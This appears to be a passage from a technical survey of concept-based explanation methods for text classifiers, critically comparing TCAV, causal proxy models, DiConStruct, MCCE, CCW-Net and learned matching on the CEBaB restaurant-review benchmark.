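A defender of TCAV could object that the benchmark withholds the intended change and then marks the method down for not knowing it. The repair would take several steps. TCAV would need a direction that runs from bad service to good, and the labels of the other concepts, so that the direction did not also point towards good food. It would need to know which way to move and how far. The researcher would then have to run the rest of the network at both points and subtract:

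f(h + t·v) − f(h)

Here h is the internal representation, v is the direction, t is the distance, and f is only the later layers of the network. This might well estimate concept effects better than the version in CEBaB. But it edits the representation to imitate a counterfactual text, so it is no longer an attribution method and loses the convenience of scoring a concept without specifying a change. Abraham and colleagues suggest a similar extension for INLP, which could use the direction and the labels to improve on Approx.

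The objection is right about what a low score means. Attribution methods address the looser question of which concepts matter to a model, and a researcher may want to know that before deciding which changes to study. The original TCAV score is a share of inputs, so it does not estimate how the model's prediction for the lobster review would change if the waiter became friendly. The CEBaB results are good evidence against reading the score as such an estimate, but weaker evidence against using it to screen for concepts.

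But attribution methods sometimes fail on the looser question too. Goyal and colleagues ran TCAV in its original form on the coloured bars, and it gave the maximum score to a colour that had no effect. Toker and colleagues designed order-faithfulness partly for methods whose scores have an arbitrary scale. It checks, for each class, whether the estimated difference between the effects of two concept changes has the same sign as the true difference, so multiplying all of a method's scores by ten doesn't change the result. In their 2026 tests, they used ConceptSHAP only to rank concepts, and matching still did better.

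### Whether concept attributions reproduce the model's outputs

Kumar and Ahuja tested attribution methods on a task closer to the methods' purpose of accounting for the outputs a model actually gives. The methods they examined find concepts in images without labels. Each explanation represents concepts as directions in the network's final internal representation and gives each one an importance score. Kumar and Ahuja's measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), multiplies each concept's strength in an image by its importance, adds up the products for each class, and compares the totals with the model's outputs. They kept the calculation simple because it stands for what a person would do when reading the explanation.

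They first checked the measures themselves, using the classifier's own final-layer weights as a perfect explanation and then making it worse by randomising the importances, and finally the directions too. An earlier measure from the creators of ICE, one of the methods tested, still gave a perfect score when the importances were random, because it ignored them. One version of the measure that came with ConceptSHAP reproduced the model's top class for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and for 98% with the random one. Of the three measures, only SURF ranked the explanations correctly.

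The table gives results for a network that classifies photographs of objects, with five concepts per class. The probability error ranges from 0 to 1. The rank correlation compares the order of the classes, regardless of the size of the scores.

| Explanation | Probability error | Top class reproduced | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.20 | 99.2% | 0.37 |
| HU-MCD | 0.38 | 99.7% | 0.15 |
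| MCD | 0.43 | 99.4% | 0.15 |
| ICE | 0.63 | 98.9% | 0.09 |
| CRAFT | 0.88 | 90.6% | 0.07 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.88 | 6.3% | 0.01 |
| CDISCO | 0.93 | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Control: correct directions, random importances | 0.86 | 97.5% | 0.13 |
| Control: everything random | 0.88 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

ConceptSHAP was about as far from the model's probabilities as a random explanation. Five of the methods found the top class at least 90% of the time, but this is a weak test because the control with random importances did too. The rank correlations are also low, so an arbitrary scale can't explain the poor results. Using more concepts didn't reliably help either. ConceptSHAP, ICE, CRAFT and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure as the number of concepts grew.

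Kumar and Ahuja give two likely reasons. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so those concepts describe images of other classes badly. Most also don't require the concepts to account for all of the model's class scores.

These results make it less likely that ConceptSHAP failed on restaurant reviews only because the benchmark measured the wrong thing. The evidence is indirect, though, because ConceptSHAP used directions learned from human labels in CEBaB, while here it had to discover its own, in images. SURF also measures agreement on inputs the model has already processed, not the effect of changing them. The final-layer weights get a perfect SURF score even though they contain no estimate of how friendlier service would change a restaurant's rating.

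## Causal proxy models: training a copy to predict counterfactual outputs

A causal proxy model (CPM) is a second network that takes the whole review as input and predicts what the explained model would output if one concept were different. Wu and colleagues train it on pairs of reviews that differ in one concept label. A CPM is meant to avoid the noise that a single random match adds by using another diner's review, and to use the information in the text that a regression on concept labels leaves out.

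The proxy, g, starts as a copy of the explained model f, with the same architecture and weights. Training changes g's weights while f stays frozen. On an ordinary review, g should give the same output as f. When g also receives an instruction to change a concept, it should give the output that f gives for the other review in the pair.

### Naming the change with a token

The first of these goals has its own term in the training objective, the imitation loss:

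L_mimic = CE( f(x), g(x) )

The cross-entropy between two lists of probabilities, a and b, is CE(a, b) = −Σ a_k log b_k. For a given a, it is smallest when b equals a. Wu and colleagues soften both lists before comparing them, which amounts to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to one. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 become about 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27, so the less likely ratings count for more.

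The input version of the proxy receives its instruction as an extra token, an invented word at the end of the review. Each combination of a concept and a new value has its own token, which makes 12 for the four restaurant concepts. A token starts out as random numbers and acquires its meaning through a second loss:

L_in = CE( f(x̃), g(x; t) )

Here x̃ is the partner review and t is the token. The total loss is L_mimic + 3 L_in.

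Take the lobster review with the rude waiter, and let its partner be the pizza review with good service. With the invented probabilities used earlier, one training step goes as follows:

1. The frozen model f reads both reviews. For three, four and five stars, it gives the lobster review 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the pizza review 0, 0.6 and 0.4.
2. The copy g reads the lobster review alone. The imitation loss compares its output with f's output for the same review.
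3. The copy reads the lobster review again, followed by the token for positive service. The second loss compares this output with f's output for the pizza review.
4. A small adjustment to the copy's weights and to the token reduces both losses.

No partner is needed once training is over. To explain a prediction, the researcher adds the token, runs the copy once and subtracts the explained model's actual output:

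estimate = g(x; t) − f(x)

Suppose that after training on many such pairs, the copy outputs 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for the lobster review with the token. The estimated effect is then −0.1, −0.2 and +0.3. Its L2 distance from the reference effect is 0.24, about half the 0.49 of the pizza match.

### Swapping part of the hidden state

The hidden-state version gives each concept its own slice of the copy's internal representation instead of a token. It uses interchange intervention training, a technique from earlier work by Atticus Geiger, one of the CPM's creators. In BERT, the slices come from the 768 numbers that the tenth of its twelve layers computes at the first position in the text. Each of the four restaurant concepts gets 192 numbers, which uses all 768.

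To change the service in the lobster review, the researcher picks a source review s that has good service, such as "Awful pasta, lovely staff". The copy processes the source, and the researcher saves the service slice. The copy then processes the lobster review up to the tenth layer, where the saved slice replaces the lobster review's own, and continues to the output. The loss is

L_hi = CE( f(x̃), g(x; H ← H(s)) )

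where H is the slice for the concept being changed and H(s) is its value for the source review.

The source review must have the right service, but its food, ambiance and noise can be anything. This makes the copy separate the concepts. If the service slice also contained information about food, the lobster review would receive information about the awful pasta as well as the lovely staff, which would lower its predicted rating. The loss would penalise this lower rating because the training target comes from a review with good food. Another loss, L_multi, trains a small network to predict each concept's label from its slice. The total loss is L_mimic + L_multi + 3 L_hi.

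Slices also let a researcher trace which words affect the output through a particular concept. Wu and colleagues tried this on a review that complains about loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the friendly waiters and delicious pasta. In a version trained without L_multi, "loud" stood out for noise, and "friendly" and "waiter" for service, but "delicious" also counted towards service. In the complete model, the words' total contribution through the food slice was negative (−0.88), even though the review praises the pasta. Earlier in training it had been as high as +1.54. This is only one review, but it is a reason not to assume that a slice contains only its concept.

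### Edited pairs and sampled pairs

Wu and colleagues trained separate proxies on two sets of pairs from CEBaB. The first has 19,684 pairs of human-edited versions of the same review. The second has 74,574 pairs of unrelated reviews that agree on every concept label but one. These pairs are sampled from the 1,755 reviews in the exclusive training set, about 42 pairs per review. Approx uses the same kind of match, which is more realistic for anyone who has concept labels but cannot pay for edits. The sampled set also includes "null" pairs, which match a review with itself to train the proxy to change nothing.

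Even the sampled version used human edits to decide when to stop training. Wu and colleagues checked the proxy's cosine distance on the development set, whose reference effects come from edited reviews. A researcher with no edited reviews would need another stopping rule, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well the proxy would do with one.

### Results on restaurant reviews

The table shows errors for BERT with five star ratings, averaged over three training runs. The first row shows the best score on each measure from any earlier method.

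| Method | Training pairs or examples | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier methods | none | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Random review | none | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Input proxy | sampled | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Hidden-state proxy | sampled | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3 | sampled | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| S-Learner | edited | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Input proxy | edited | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
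| Hidden-state proxy | edited | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3 | edited | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Both proxies beat the best earlier score on every measure, even with sampled pairs. They also have a lower cosine distance than the random review, which no method in the original comparison achieved. The results for the other classifiers are similar. Across two versions of the proxy, two kinds of pairs, four classifiers and three measures, the proxy beat the best earlier score in 47 of 48 comparisons. The exception is the hidden-state version trained on sampled pairs, which tied the best earlier norm difference for RoBERTa at 0.45.

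L2 distances for the other three classifiers show how much the pairs matter:

| Classifier | Best earlier | Input proxy, sampled | Hidden-state proxy, sampled | Input proxy, edited | Hidden-state proxy, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Switching from sampled to edited pairs usually lowers the error more than switching from the best earlier method to a proxy does. The choice between the two versions of the proxy matters much less. Wu and colleagues chose the layer and size of the slices using test-set scores, which slightly favours the hidden-state version, so small differences between the two versions mean little.

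The S-Learner barely improved when it received the edited reviews as extra data, with its L2 distance for BERT falling from 0.74 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues conclude that the proxies' advantage comes from training on counterfactual targets, not from having more data. The S-Learner is a weak test of this because it is a logistic regression on four labels and cannot use the fact that two texts are versions of the same review. The ablations described below are better evidence.

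### GPT-3 as a rival

Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, to rewrite each test review, then ran the model being explained on the rewritten text. The prompt contained six example pairs when they were human edits and four when they were sampled matches. Generating about 4,000 texts from each kind of example cost roughly $50.

With edited examples, GPT-3 did about as well for BERT as the proxies did, and it had the lowest error for the LSTM (0.49 on L2 distance). With sampled examples, its L2 and cosine distances were clearly worse than the proxies'. The reviews in each sampled pair had only their labels in common, so GPT-3 followed that pattern and replaced the whole review instead of editing it. For example, when asked to make the service positive in a review of a couple's disappointing visit to a celebrity chef's restaurant, it wrote, "The service was amazing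 and the food was alright."

Wu and colleagues describe GPT-3 as significantly worse than the proxies on sampled pairs, but it wasn't worse on norm difference, where it scored 0.35 for BERT and 0.36 for RoBERTa, while the proxies scored between 0.38 and 0.45. A new text adds noise that a trained average lacks, and noise can help on this measure, as the previous section showed.

### Removing parts of the training

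Wu and colleagues tested which parts of the hidden-state version are necessary, using edited pairs. The results for BERT are:

| Version | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference | F1 on star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Without the label-reading loss (L_multi) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Without the swapping loss (L_hi) | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
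| Original classifier, no further training | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random weights | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

Without the swapping loss, the error is almost as high as with no further training. The same network can still learn to store each concept's label in the right slice, but it is no longer trained to predict how the explained model's output changes when a label changes. This supports Wu and colleagues' explanation of the S-Learner result.

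The original classifier matches its own outputs exactly on real reviews, yet swapping its slices gives an L2 distance of 0.80. How well a proxy reproduces the explained model's actual outputs therefore indicates very little about how good its counterfactual predictions are. The last row is another reason to be cautious about cosine distance. A network with random weights can hardly classify reviews, but its cosine distance is lower than that of INLP, the best of the earlier methods on this measure for BERT.

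The choice of source review also matters. Choosing it at random, without checking that it has the desired concept value, raised the L2 distance from 0.45 to 0.70. Labels predicted from the slices worked as well as human labels, with a distance of 0.43, so the proxy can be used on a pool of unlabelled reviews. Wider slices generally did better, though with diminishing gains, and so did slices from later layers. BERT and RoBERTa did slightly worse at the last layer, perhaps because the network needs some layers after the swap to process the new information.

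The edited reviews add little when used only as extra candidates for matching. When Wu and colleagues let Approx draw from them too, its L2 distance for BERT fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. The edited reviews help the proxy because each one is paired with its original.

### What the proxy learns from its matches

A review with a given set of labels has many possible partners, each with its own output. Write a_i for the outputs of these partners, ā for their average, and b for the proxy's prediction. Because cross-entropy is linear in its first argument,

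average of CE(a_i, b) = CE(ā, b)

and the right-hand side is smallest when b = ā. The ideal proxy therefore predicts the average output over the matches. (Strictly, it averages the softened probabilities, which can shift the result a little. For two matches with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 in a two-way task, it would predict 0.74 instead of 0.70.)

This explains much of the improvement over Approx. In the previous section's numerical example, a random match gave an estimated effect of 0.3 stars when the true effect was 0.7. An ideal proxy trained on sampled pairs would predict 4.6 stars, the average for reviews with the new labels. Subtracting the lobster review's actual 4.0 gives an effect of 0.6.

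The same section's algebra implies that replacing one match with the average of unlimited matches halves the squared error, which lowers the typical error by 29%. The input proxy's L2 distance is 20% to 24% lower than Approx's, depending on the classifier. This rough comparison suggests that the proxy trained on sampled pairs works mostly by averaging matches. Gat and colleagues later compared proxies with averaged matches directly.

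Sampled pairs don't train the proxy to use anything in the review beyond its concept labels. The partner's author never saw the lobster review, so once the labels are known, the lobster, the writing style and the strength of feeling don't help predict the partner's output. For a gushing review with the same labels that already scores 4.4, the ideal proxy again predicts 4.6, an effect of only 0.2. If the diner would have gushed just as much with a friendly waiter, the counterfactual might score 5.0 and the true effect would be 0.6. The null pairs and the imitation loss do reward the copy for preserving such details when nothing changes, and some of this may carry over to real changes, but training on the sampled pairs discourages it.

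In an edited pair, the edited review still mentions the lobster and usually keeps the author's tone. The proxy can therefore learn from these pairs how much of what is peculiar to a review remains when a concept changes. This is the quantity ρ, which the label regression had no data to estimate.

Edited pairs reduced the input proxy's L2 distance by a further 21% to 30%, more than the algebra would predict. If ρ is between 0.1 and 0.3, as the S-Learner's results imply, carrying over a fixed share of the peculiarity lowers the typical error by at most 5%. A network that reads the full text can do better than a fixed share, so some of the gain is probably real.

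Another part may come from the benchmark. The same group of crowdworkers wrote the training edits and the test edits, following the same instructions, so the proxy can also learn their habits. If workers who remove a complaint about the ambiance often make the whole visit sound better, as in the "hated" and "loved" pair described earlier, a proxy that predicts the extra jump in the classifier's output gets a better score without estimating the effect of ambiance any better.

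Averaging does not remove systematic differences between matches and true counterfactuals. In the invented corpus with 10% of service labels wrong, a proxy would reproduce the matching estimate of 2.28 stars instead of the correct 2.0. Its estimates would vary less from review to review, which could make the wrong answer look more reliable. The same problem arises with mediators. If the sampled pairs of CVs have the same education, the proxy learns the direct effect of gender, and no setting at explanation time can change that to the total effect.

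A proxy can also make a lack of matches hard to notice. If no review combined poor food with good service, other reviews would still provide pairs for training the poor-food token. The proxy would therefore return an estimate even for a review that praises both food and service. A regression would also extrapolate in this case, but the researcher could inspect its formula.

### The price of a second network

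The proxies in the original experiments have the same architecture as the models they explain, so they do not fit the description in the biostatistics review *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), which presents CPMs as simpler, inherently interpretable models that mimic a complex one. When Approx gives a strange answer, the researcher can read the matched review and perhaps see what went wrong. With a proxy there is no matched text to check, so it may be hard to tell whether the explained model really behaves that way or the proxy has made a mistake.

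Unlike a set of matches, a proxy works for only one explained model and has to be retrained for each new version of it. Starting from the explained model's weights also requires access to them, which a customer of a commercial model usually doesn't have. The losses need only the model's outputs, so a proxy could start from some other pretrained network, but Wu and colleagues did not test this. The set of concepts is also fixed, so adding the price of the meal as a fifth concept would mean labelling the training reviews for price, forming new pairs and training again.

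Once trained, the input version needs only one pass through a network to explain a prediction. It doesn't need a candidate set, a text generator or concept labels for the review. This suits an application that has to explain how a few known concepts affect many predictions of one stable classifier. Matching would be much less work for an audit that compares ten classifiers once.

### Deploying the proxy itself

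Wu and colleagues propose replacing the explained model with its proxy, which would then both classify reviews and explain its own classifications. This would leave one black box instead of two, but it is only attractive if the proxy classifies about as well as the original. For the three larger networks it does, with F1 scores within 0.03 of the originals'. The LSTM's F1 score dropped further in some versions, from 0.60 to 0.54 in the worst case.

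The researchers then measured how well each proxy predicts its own counterfactual outputs, using the difference between its ordinary outputs for the two reviews as the reference effect. With edited pairs, the L2 distance of the hidden-state version fell from 0.45 to 0.38 for BERT and from 0.54 to 0.42 for the LSTM. Wu and colleagues report that both versions explain themselves better than they explain the original model. However, the input version trained on sampled pairs had the same average scores in both tests, for every classifier and measure.

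These numbers are hard to compare because they come from explaining different classifiers. A classifier that responded less to service would have smaller reference effects, so its explanations could have smaller errors without being any better. An L2 distance of 0.38 is also still large. Always answering "no effect" for the original BERT classifier would give a distance of about 0.8, so the best self-explanations have roughly half that error.

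Whether to replace the model depends on why someone wants an explanation. A company choosing a new review classifier could reasonably prefer one with a built-in estimate of concept effects. An auditor investigating why an existing CV-screening model rejected certain applicants can't use the replacement, because it did not make those decisions. Even if the two models have similar F1 scores, they may reject different people.

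The hidden-state version can also remove a concept's influence on a prediction by swapping in a slice from a review that doesn't mention the concept. When Wu and colleagues did this for food, the correlation between food labels and predicted ratings fell by 57.5%. The correlations for other concepts also changed, which they list as a problem for future work. Some change is expected even if the slices are perfectly separate. In the invented corpus, for example, removing food's influence would cut the raw gap between good and poor service from 2.2 stars to 1.0, even though the model would respond to service as before.

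### Later proxies

Later work has mostly tried to make the proxy's internal structure easier to understand. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) uses a proxy for binary classifiers that is structured as a causal graph. A network computes one background value per concept from the input, and a training penalty keeps these values independent. Each concept's predicted probability depends on its background value and on the concepts that point to it in the graph, and the last node predicts the classifier's score. The graph comes from experts or from an algorithm that infers causal links from data. To estimate a concept's effect, the researcher sets it to present or absent and recomputes the final score.

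Unlike a CPM, a graph with arrows between concepts could in principle distinguish total from direct effects. But Moreira and colleagues specify that the other concepts' predictions stay fixed when the score is recomputed. Taken literally, this gives a direct effect, although they call it the total concept effect.

They tested the method on bird photographs and on an online retailer's transactions, where the task was to detect fraud. Fidelity, defined as 1 minus the mean absolute difference from the explained model's score, was as follows for the neural-network classifiers:

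| Proxy | Birds | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DiConStruct, same edge strengths for every input | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| DiConStruct, edge strengths that vary by input | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Concept bottleneck (predicts the score from concepts only) | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 96.3% | 97.9% |

The version in the second row receives the explained model's score as one of its inputs, so its result is less impressive than it looks. All four rows report agreement on actual inputs, and in the ablations above, the original BERT classifier had perfect agreement of this kind but still failed as a proxy. *DiConStruct* does not test the method against counterfactual inputs, so the accuracy of the method's estimated effects is unknown. The method also assumes that the concepts are binary and that they account for everything the classifier responds to, which Moreira and colleagues acknowledge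 is a strong assumption.

*MCCE* addresses missing concepts directly. It is a linear regression on the labelled concepts plus some "pseudo-concepts", which are features of the text's internal representation that the labels cannot linearly predict. In a test on CEBaB with one or two of the four concepts hidden, it did about as well as an input CPM trained on human edits. For BERT with two hidden concepts, the L2 distances were 1.02 for MCCE, 1.01 for the CPM, 1.29 for the S-Learner and 1.52 for Approx. These errors are much larger than in the original benchmark, so only comparisons within this test are meaningful. The CPM's distance was almost the same with one concept hidden (0.98). This makes sense, because a human editor keeps the other concepts fixed whether or not they are labelled.

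The pseudo-concepts probably help by improving individual predictions, not by removing the bias from hidden concepts, as the paper suggests. They carry some of a review's unlabelled features over to its predicted counterfactual output, as a CPM trained on edited pairs can. In a least-squares regression, adding variables that are uncorrelated with the existing ones leaves the existing coefficients unchanged. If noise in the restaurant is unlabelled and tends to accompany poor service, the coefficient of service is therefore exactly as biased as before.

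In November 2026, Rountree, Verma and colleagues introduced CCW-Net in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. CCW-Net wraps a frozen network in a layer of concepts. The wrapper turns the network's last internal representation into one vector per concept and computes its own output from those vectors. Its additional losses require that absent concepts have no effect on the output, that present concepts are enough to produce the correct output, and that the concepts' contributions add up. For counterfactuals, these losses use concept vectors drawn from a generative model instead of counterfactual inputs.

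On a simulated task in which one aircraft follows another, concepts that were present accounted for 94.5% of the effect on the wrapper's output, compared with 88.1% without the additional losses. For an earlier wrapper, the share was 50.0%, as expected if two of four equally influential concepts were present. In the ablation tests, 10% label noise reduced the share from 97.3% to 71.6% but only slightly reduced the accuracy of the wrapper's concept predictions, so checking that accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

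Rountree and colleagues state that these effects belong to the wrapper's concept vectors, and they make no claim about the effect of changing an input. The wrapper also learns from the correct outputs for the task, not from the frozen network's outputs. A high share therefore means that the wrapper relies on the right concepts, but the original network may rely on others. The additive loss could also hide interactions between concepts that an auditor wants to find. If the original classifier gives good food less weight when service is poor, a wrapper trained to keep the two contributions separate will tend to leave that interaction out.

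## Learned similarity and averaging over several matches, 2023

A causal proxy model works for only one classifier, and it gives the researcher no matched text to read. Gat and colleagues kept matching but trained the search for matches. They used a large language model to write training examples, but their method searches only real reviews when it explains a prediction. The search doesn't use the outputs of the classifier being explained, so researchers can use the same matches for any classifier.

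The search relies on an encoder, φ, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers. To change the service in review x to positive, the method takes every candidate with positive service and picks the one most similar to x:

match = the candidate x_j with C_j = c′ that has the highest cos( φ(x), φ(x_j) )

Only the target concept needs a label in the candidate set.

An ordinary encoder might put two lobster reviews close together even if one diner loved the lobster and the other disliked it. Gat and colleagues started with such an encoder, a Sentence Transformer trained to identify texts with similar meanings, and trained it further to detect differences in the confounders. They trained a separate encoder for each target concept because food is a confounder when service is the target, and vice versa.

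### Four kinds of training example

For each training review and intended change, the encoder sees four other texts. These are the toy examples for giving the lobster review a friendly waiter:

| Kind of text | Toy review | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." | ChatGPT changes the service |
| Valid match | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." | Real review with the same confounder labels |
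| Wrongly edited text | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." | ChatGPT changes another concept, here ambiance |
| Invalid match | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." | Real review with different confounder labels |

ChatGPT wrote up to ten counterfactuals per review. Classifiers trained on the labelled reviews predicted the concepts in every text, and the researchers discarded any counterfactual in which a confounder seemed to have changed too.

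The counterfactual keeps the lobster and the diner's style, but a valid match does not. The wrongly edited text still has a rude waiter, so it should never be a candidate for this change. It is useful in training because it shares most of its words with the original, so ranking it below the pizza review trains the encoder to give the right ambiance more weight than shared wording.

Training uses a *contrastive loss*, which is low when the encoder places x closer to one set of texts, P, than to another, N:

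L(x, P, N) = −log [ Σ_P exp(s/τ) / ( Σ_P exp(s/τ) + Σ_N exp(s/τ) ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between x and each text in the set, and τ is a constant, 0.1, that makes the loss sensitive to small differences in similarity. If P and N contain one text each, with similarities to x of 0.9 and 0.7 respectively, the loss is 0.13. It rises to 0.69 if the two similarities are equal and to 2.13 if they are swapped.

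The total loss adds six of these terms, one for each pair of kinds. The published formula repeats one pair and omits the pair of valid and invalid matches, apparently by mistake. Together, the six terms favor a ranking with counterfactuals first, followed by valid matches, wrongly edited texts and then invalid matches. Wrongly edited texts rank above invalid matches because they may share the counterfactual's syntax or style.

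The researchers stopped training when the loss on held-out reviews was lowest. Using the error of the resulting explanations instead would have tied the encoder to a particular classifier.

### Results with a single match

Gat and colleagues tested the method on CEBaB. They split 1,463 reviews from the exclusive training set in half, training the encoders and label classifiers on one half and using the other as the candidate set. There are 81 possible combinations of concept labels, so the candidate set has about nine reviews per combination on average.

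The five explained models included DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), BERT and RoBERTa, all trained to predict star ratings. The other two were Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which received only a written instruction to rate the review. The errors below are averages over the three distances, the five models and all 24 concept changes:

| Method | One match or text | Ten matches or texts |
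|---|---|---|
| Propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Random candidate | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Encoder tuned to predict star ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary encoders (RoBERTa and Sentence Transformer) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Learned space | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| ChatGPT, no examples in the prompt | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT, three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |

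The last three methods generate new texts. With a single match, the learned space had the lowest error of any matching method for every model and distance measure. That consistency across five quite different classifiers is better evidence for the learned space than its 0.06 lead over Approx.

Propensity matching did worse than picking a candidate at random. It matches reviews on the predicted probability that they have the new concept value. This score is close to 0 for a review that complains about a rude waiter and close to 1 for most candidates with friendly service. The nearest candidates are therefore those with the lowest scores, such as lukewarm or mislabelled reviews. These matches understate the change in service, which may explain the poor result.

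The encoder tuned to predict ratings shows the danger of matching on something close to the model's output. Its average L2 distance was 0.75, the same as Approx's, but its cosine distance was 0.73, worse than the 0.60 for a random candidate. Over-matching would produce this pattern by pushing estimates toward zero, which keeps the L2 distance moderate but leaves their direction mostly noise.

Approx was at a disadvantage in one respect, because it gives no estimate when no candidate has the required labels, whereas the learned space always returns the nearest available review. A researcher may still prefer having no estimate to having one based on a bad match.

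### How many matches to average

Averaging over ten matches lowered Approx's error from 0.58 to 0.49, below the 0.52 of a single learned match. Averaging over ten random candidates gave 0.54, also better than a single Approx match. Anyone who already has a matching method can therefore gain more from averaging than from training an encoder, with almost no extra work.

The gain differs between the three distances. These averages over the five models show the change from one match to ten:

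| Method | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.49 | 0.49 → 0.42 |
| Approx | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.56 → 0.45 | 0.44 → 0.39 |
| Learned space | 0.65 → 0.57 | 0.52 → 0.43 | 0.37 → 0.37 |

Gat and colleagues report that averaging over several matches improves every method. It lowered the L2 and cosine distances for every method and model, but it sometimes raised the norm difference, probably because averaging removes the noise that helps on this measure. For BERT, the learned space's norm difference rose from 0.39 to 0.41.

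The earlier formula for averaging predicts that typical error falls by 26% from one match to ten if the matches are independent and correctly labeled. Approx's L2 distance fell by only 17%. One likely reason is that a wrong label on the original review makes the search draw from the wrong group, so all ten matches share the error. Another is that many label combinations have fewer than ten candidates to average.

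Confounders still matter, even though averaging ten random candidates works well. In the invented corpus of 100 reviews, one review praises both food and service and gets 4.5 stars. Reviews with poor food tend to have poor service too, which lowers their average to 1.7 stars. Averaging more of them at random brings the estimated effect of poor food closer to −2.8 stars, when the true effect is −2.0. Matches that also praise the service give an average estimate of −2.0. The random average can score well on individual reviews because it has low noise, but its bias would remain in an audit of average effects.

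The right number of matches to average depends on how fast their quality declines. For DistilBERT, Gat and colleagues ranked matches by similarity in the learned space and measured the L2 error at each rank, using only concept changes with more than 250 candidates. The error rose steadily with rank, so matches that were more similar in the learned space gave more accurate estimates.

When the researchers averaged the top K matches instead of using only the best one, the error was lowest around K = 20 and returned to the single-match level by K = 100. The other matching methods also had a best K, but their errors rose more slowly beyond it because their rankings separated good candidates from bad ones less well. The main results use K = 10, which was chosen arbitrarily. The researchers suggest choosing K separately for each review, which makes sense if an unusual review has only two or three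 good matches.

### Whether the generated texts help

To see which training examples matter, Gat and colleagues left out each kind in turn. They tested the resulting encoders on three pools: real reviews only, real reviews plus the human-written counterfactuals from the test set, and real reviews plus texts that ChatGPT had edited wrongly. The table gives average L2 distances:

| Encoder | Real reviews | With human counterfactuals | With wrongly edited texts |
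|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| No filtering of generated counterfactuals | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Concept labels predicted by ChatGPT | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| No counterfactuals | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| No valid matches | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| No wrongly edited texts | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| No invalid matches | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| No generated texts of either kind | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

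On real reviews, the kind of pool the method was designed for, the choice of training examples made almost no difference. An encoder trained without generated text scored 0.66, compared with 0.65 for the complete one and 0.75 for Approx. The researchers acknowledge that a good explainer is possible without a language model, and on this pool the language model contributed almost nothing.

This also makes it unlikely that the learned space beat Approx by finding diners with a similar style, because an encoder trained only on real reviews had no multiple versions of the same review from which to learn style. The encoder may instead handle uncertain labels better. Approx treats a label as certain even if its classifier gave that label a probability of only 51%, while an encoder can place an ambiguous review between two groups. Nobody has tested this explanation.

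The generated texts matter once the pool contains edited reviews. An encoder trained without wrongly edited texts was the best at finding human counterfactuals (0.06) but the worst when the pool contained wrong edits (0.83), because it had learned to rank any text that looked like the original review above the others. The complete encoder did reasonably well in both cases, which would be useful to a researcher who fills gaps in a small pool with generated texts of uneven quality.

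ChatGPT's concept labels worked as well as the human labels for training, so a researcher with unlabelled text may not need to pay annotators. ChatGPT labels the text once, before any explanations are generated, and its labels aren't added to the classifier's input.

### The limits of the candidate set

When the pool included the human counterfactuals, the complete encoder's error across all three distances was 0.09, far below the best text generator's 0.28. Gat and colleagues conclude that the quality of the pool largely determines how well matching can do. This seems right, since an encoder can only select reviews that are in the pool. The ablations also suggest this, because eight differently trained encoders searched the same real reviews and had nearly the same error.

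But the error of 0.09 is weak evidence of how accurate matching would be with a better pool of real reviews. The benchmark computes the reference effect from the same counterfactual that the researchers added to the pool, so finding it gives an error of zero. If each miss produced the usual error of 0.52, an overall error of 0.09 would mean that the encoder missed the counterfactual about one time in six. Finding a lightly edited copy of a review among hundreds of unrelated ones is also fairly easy. Even the encoder trained without generated texts had an error of only 0.10.

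Gat and colleagues only tested pools with added edits, but adding more real reviews would have been more informative. Going from 730 candidates to 73,000 would give Approx many more possible matches for rare combinations of labels. It is unclear whether this would bring the learned space anywhere near 0.28, because even a very large pool may contain no other review of the same lobster dish on a similar evening.

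The way CEBaB measures success gave the generated counterfactuals a different advantage. The worker's edit and the language model's edit both keep most of the original review, so the effect of the shared details on the classifier's output largely cancels out of the error.

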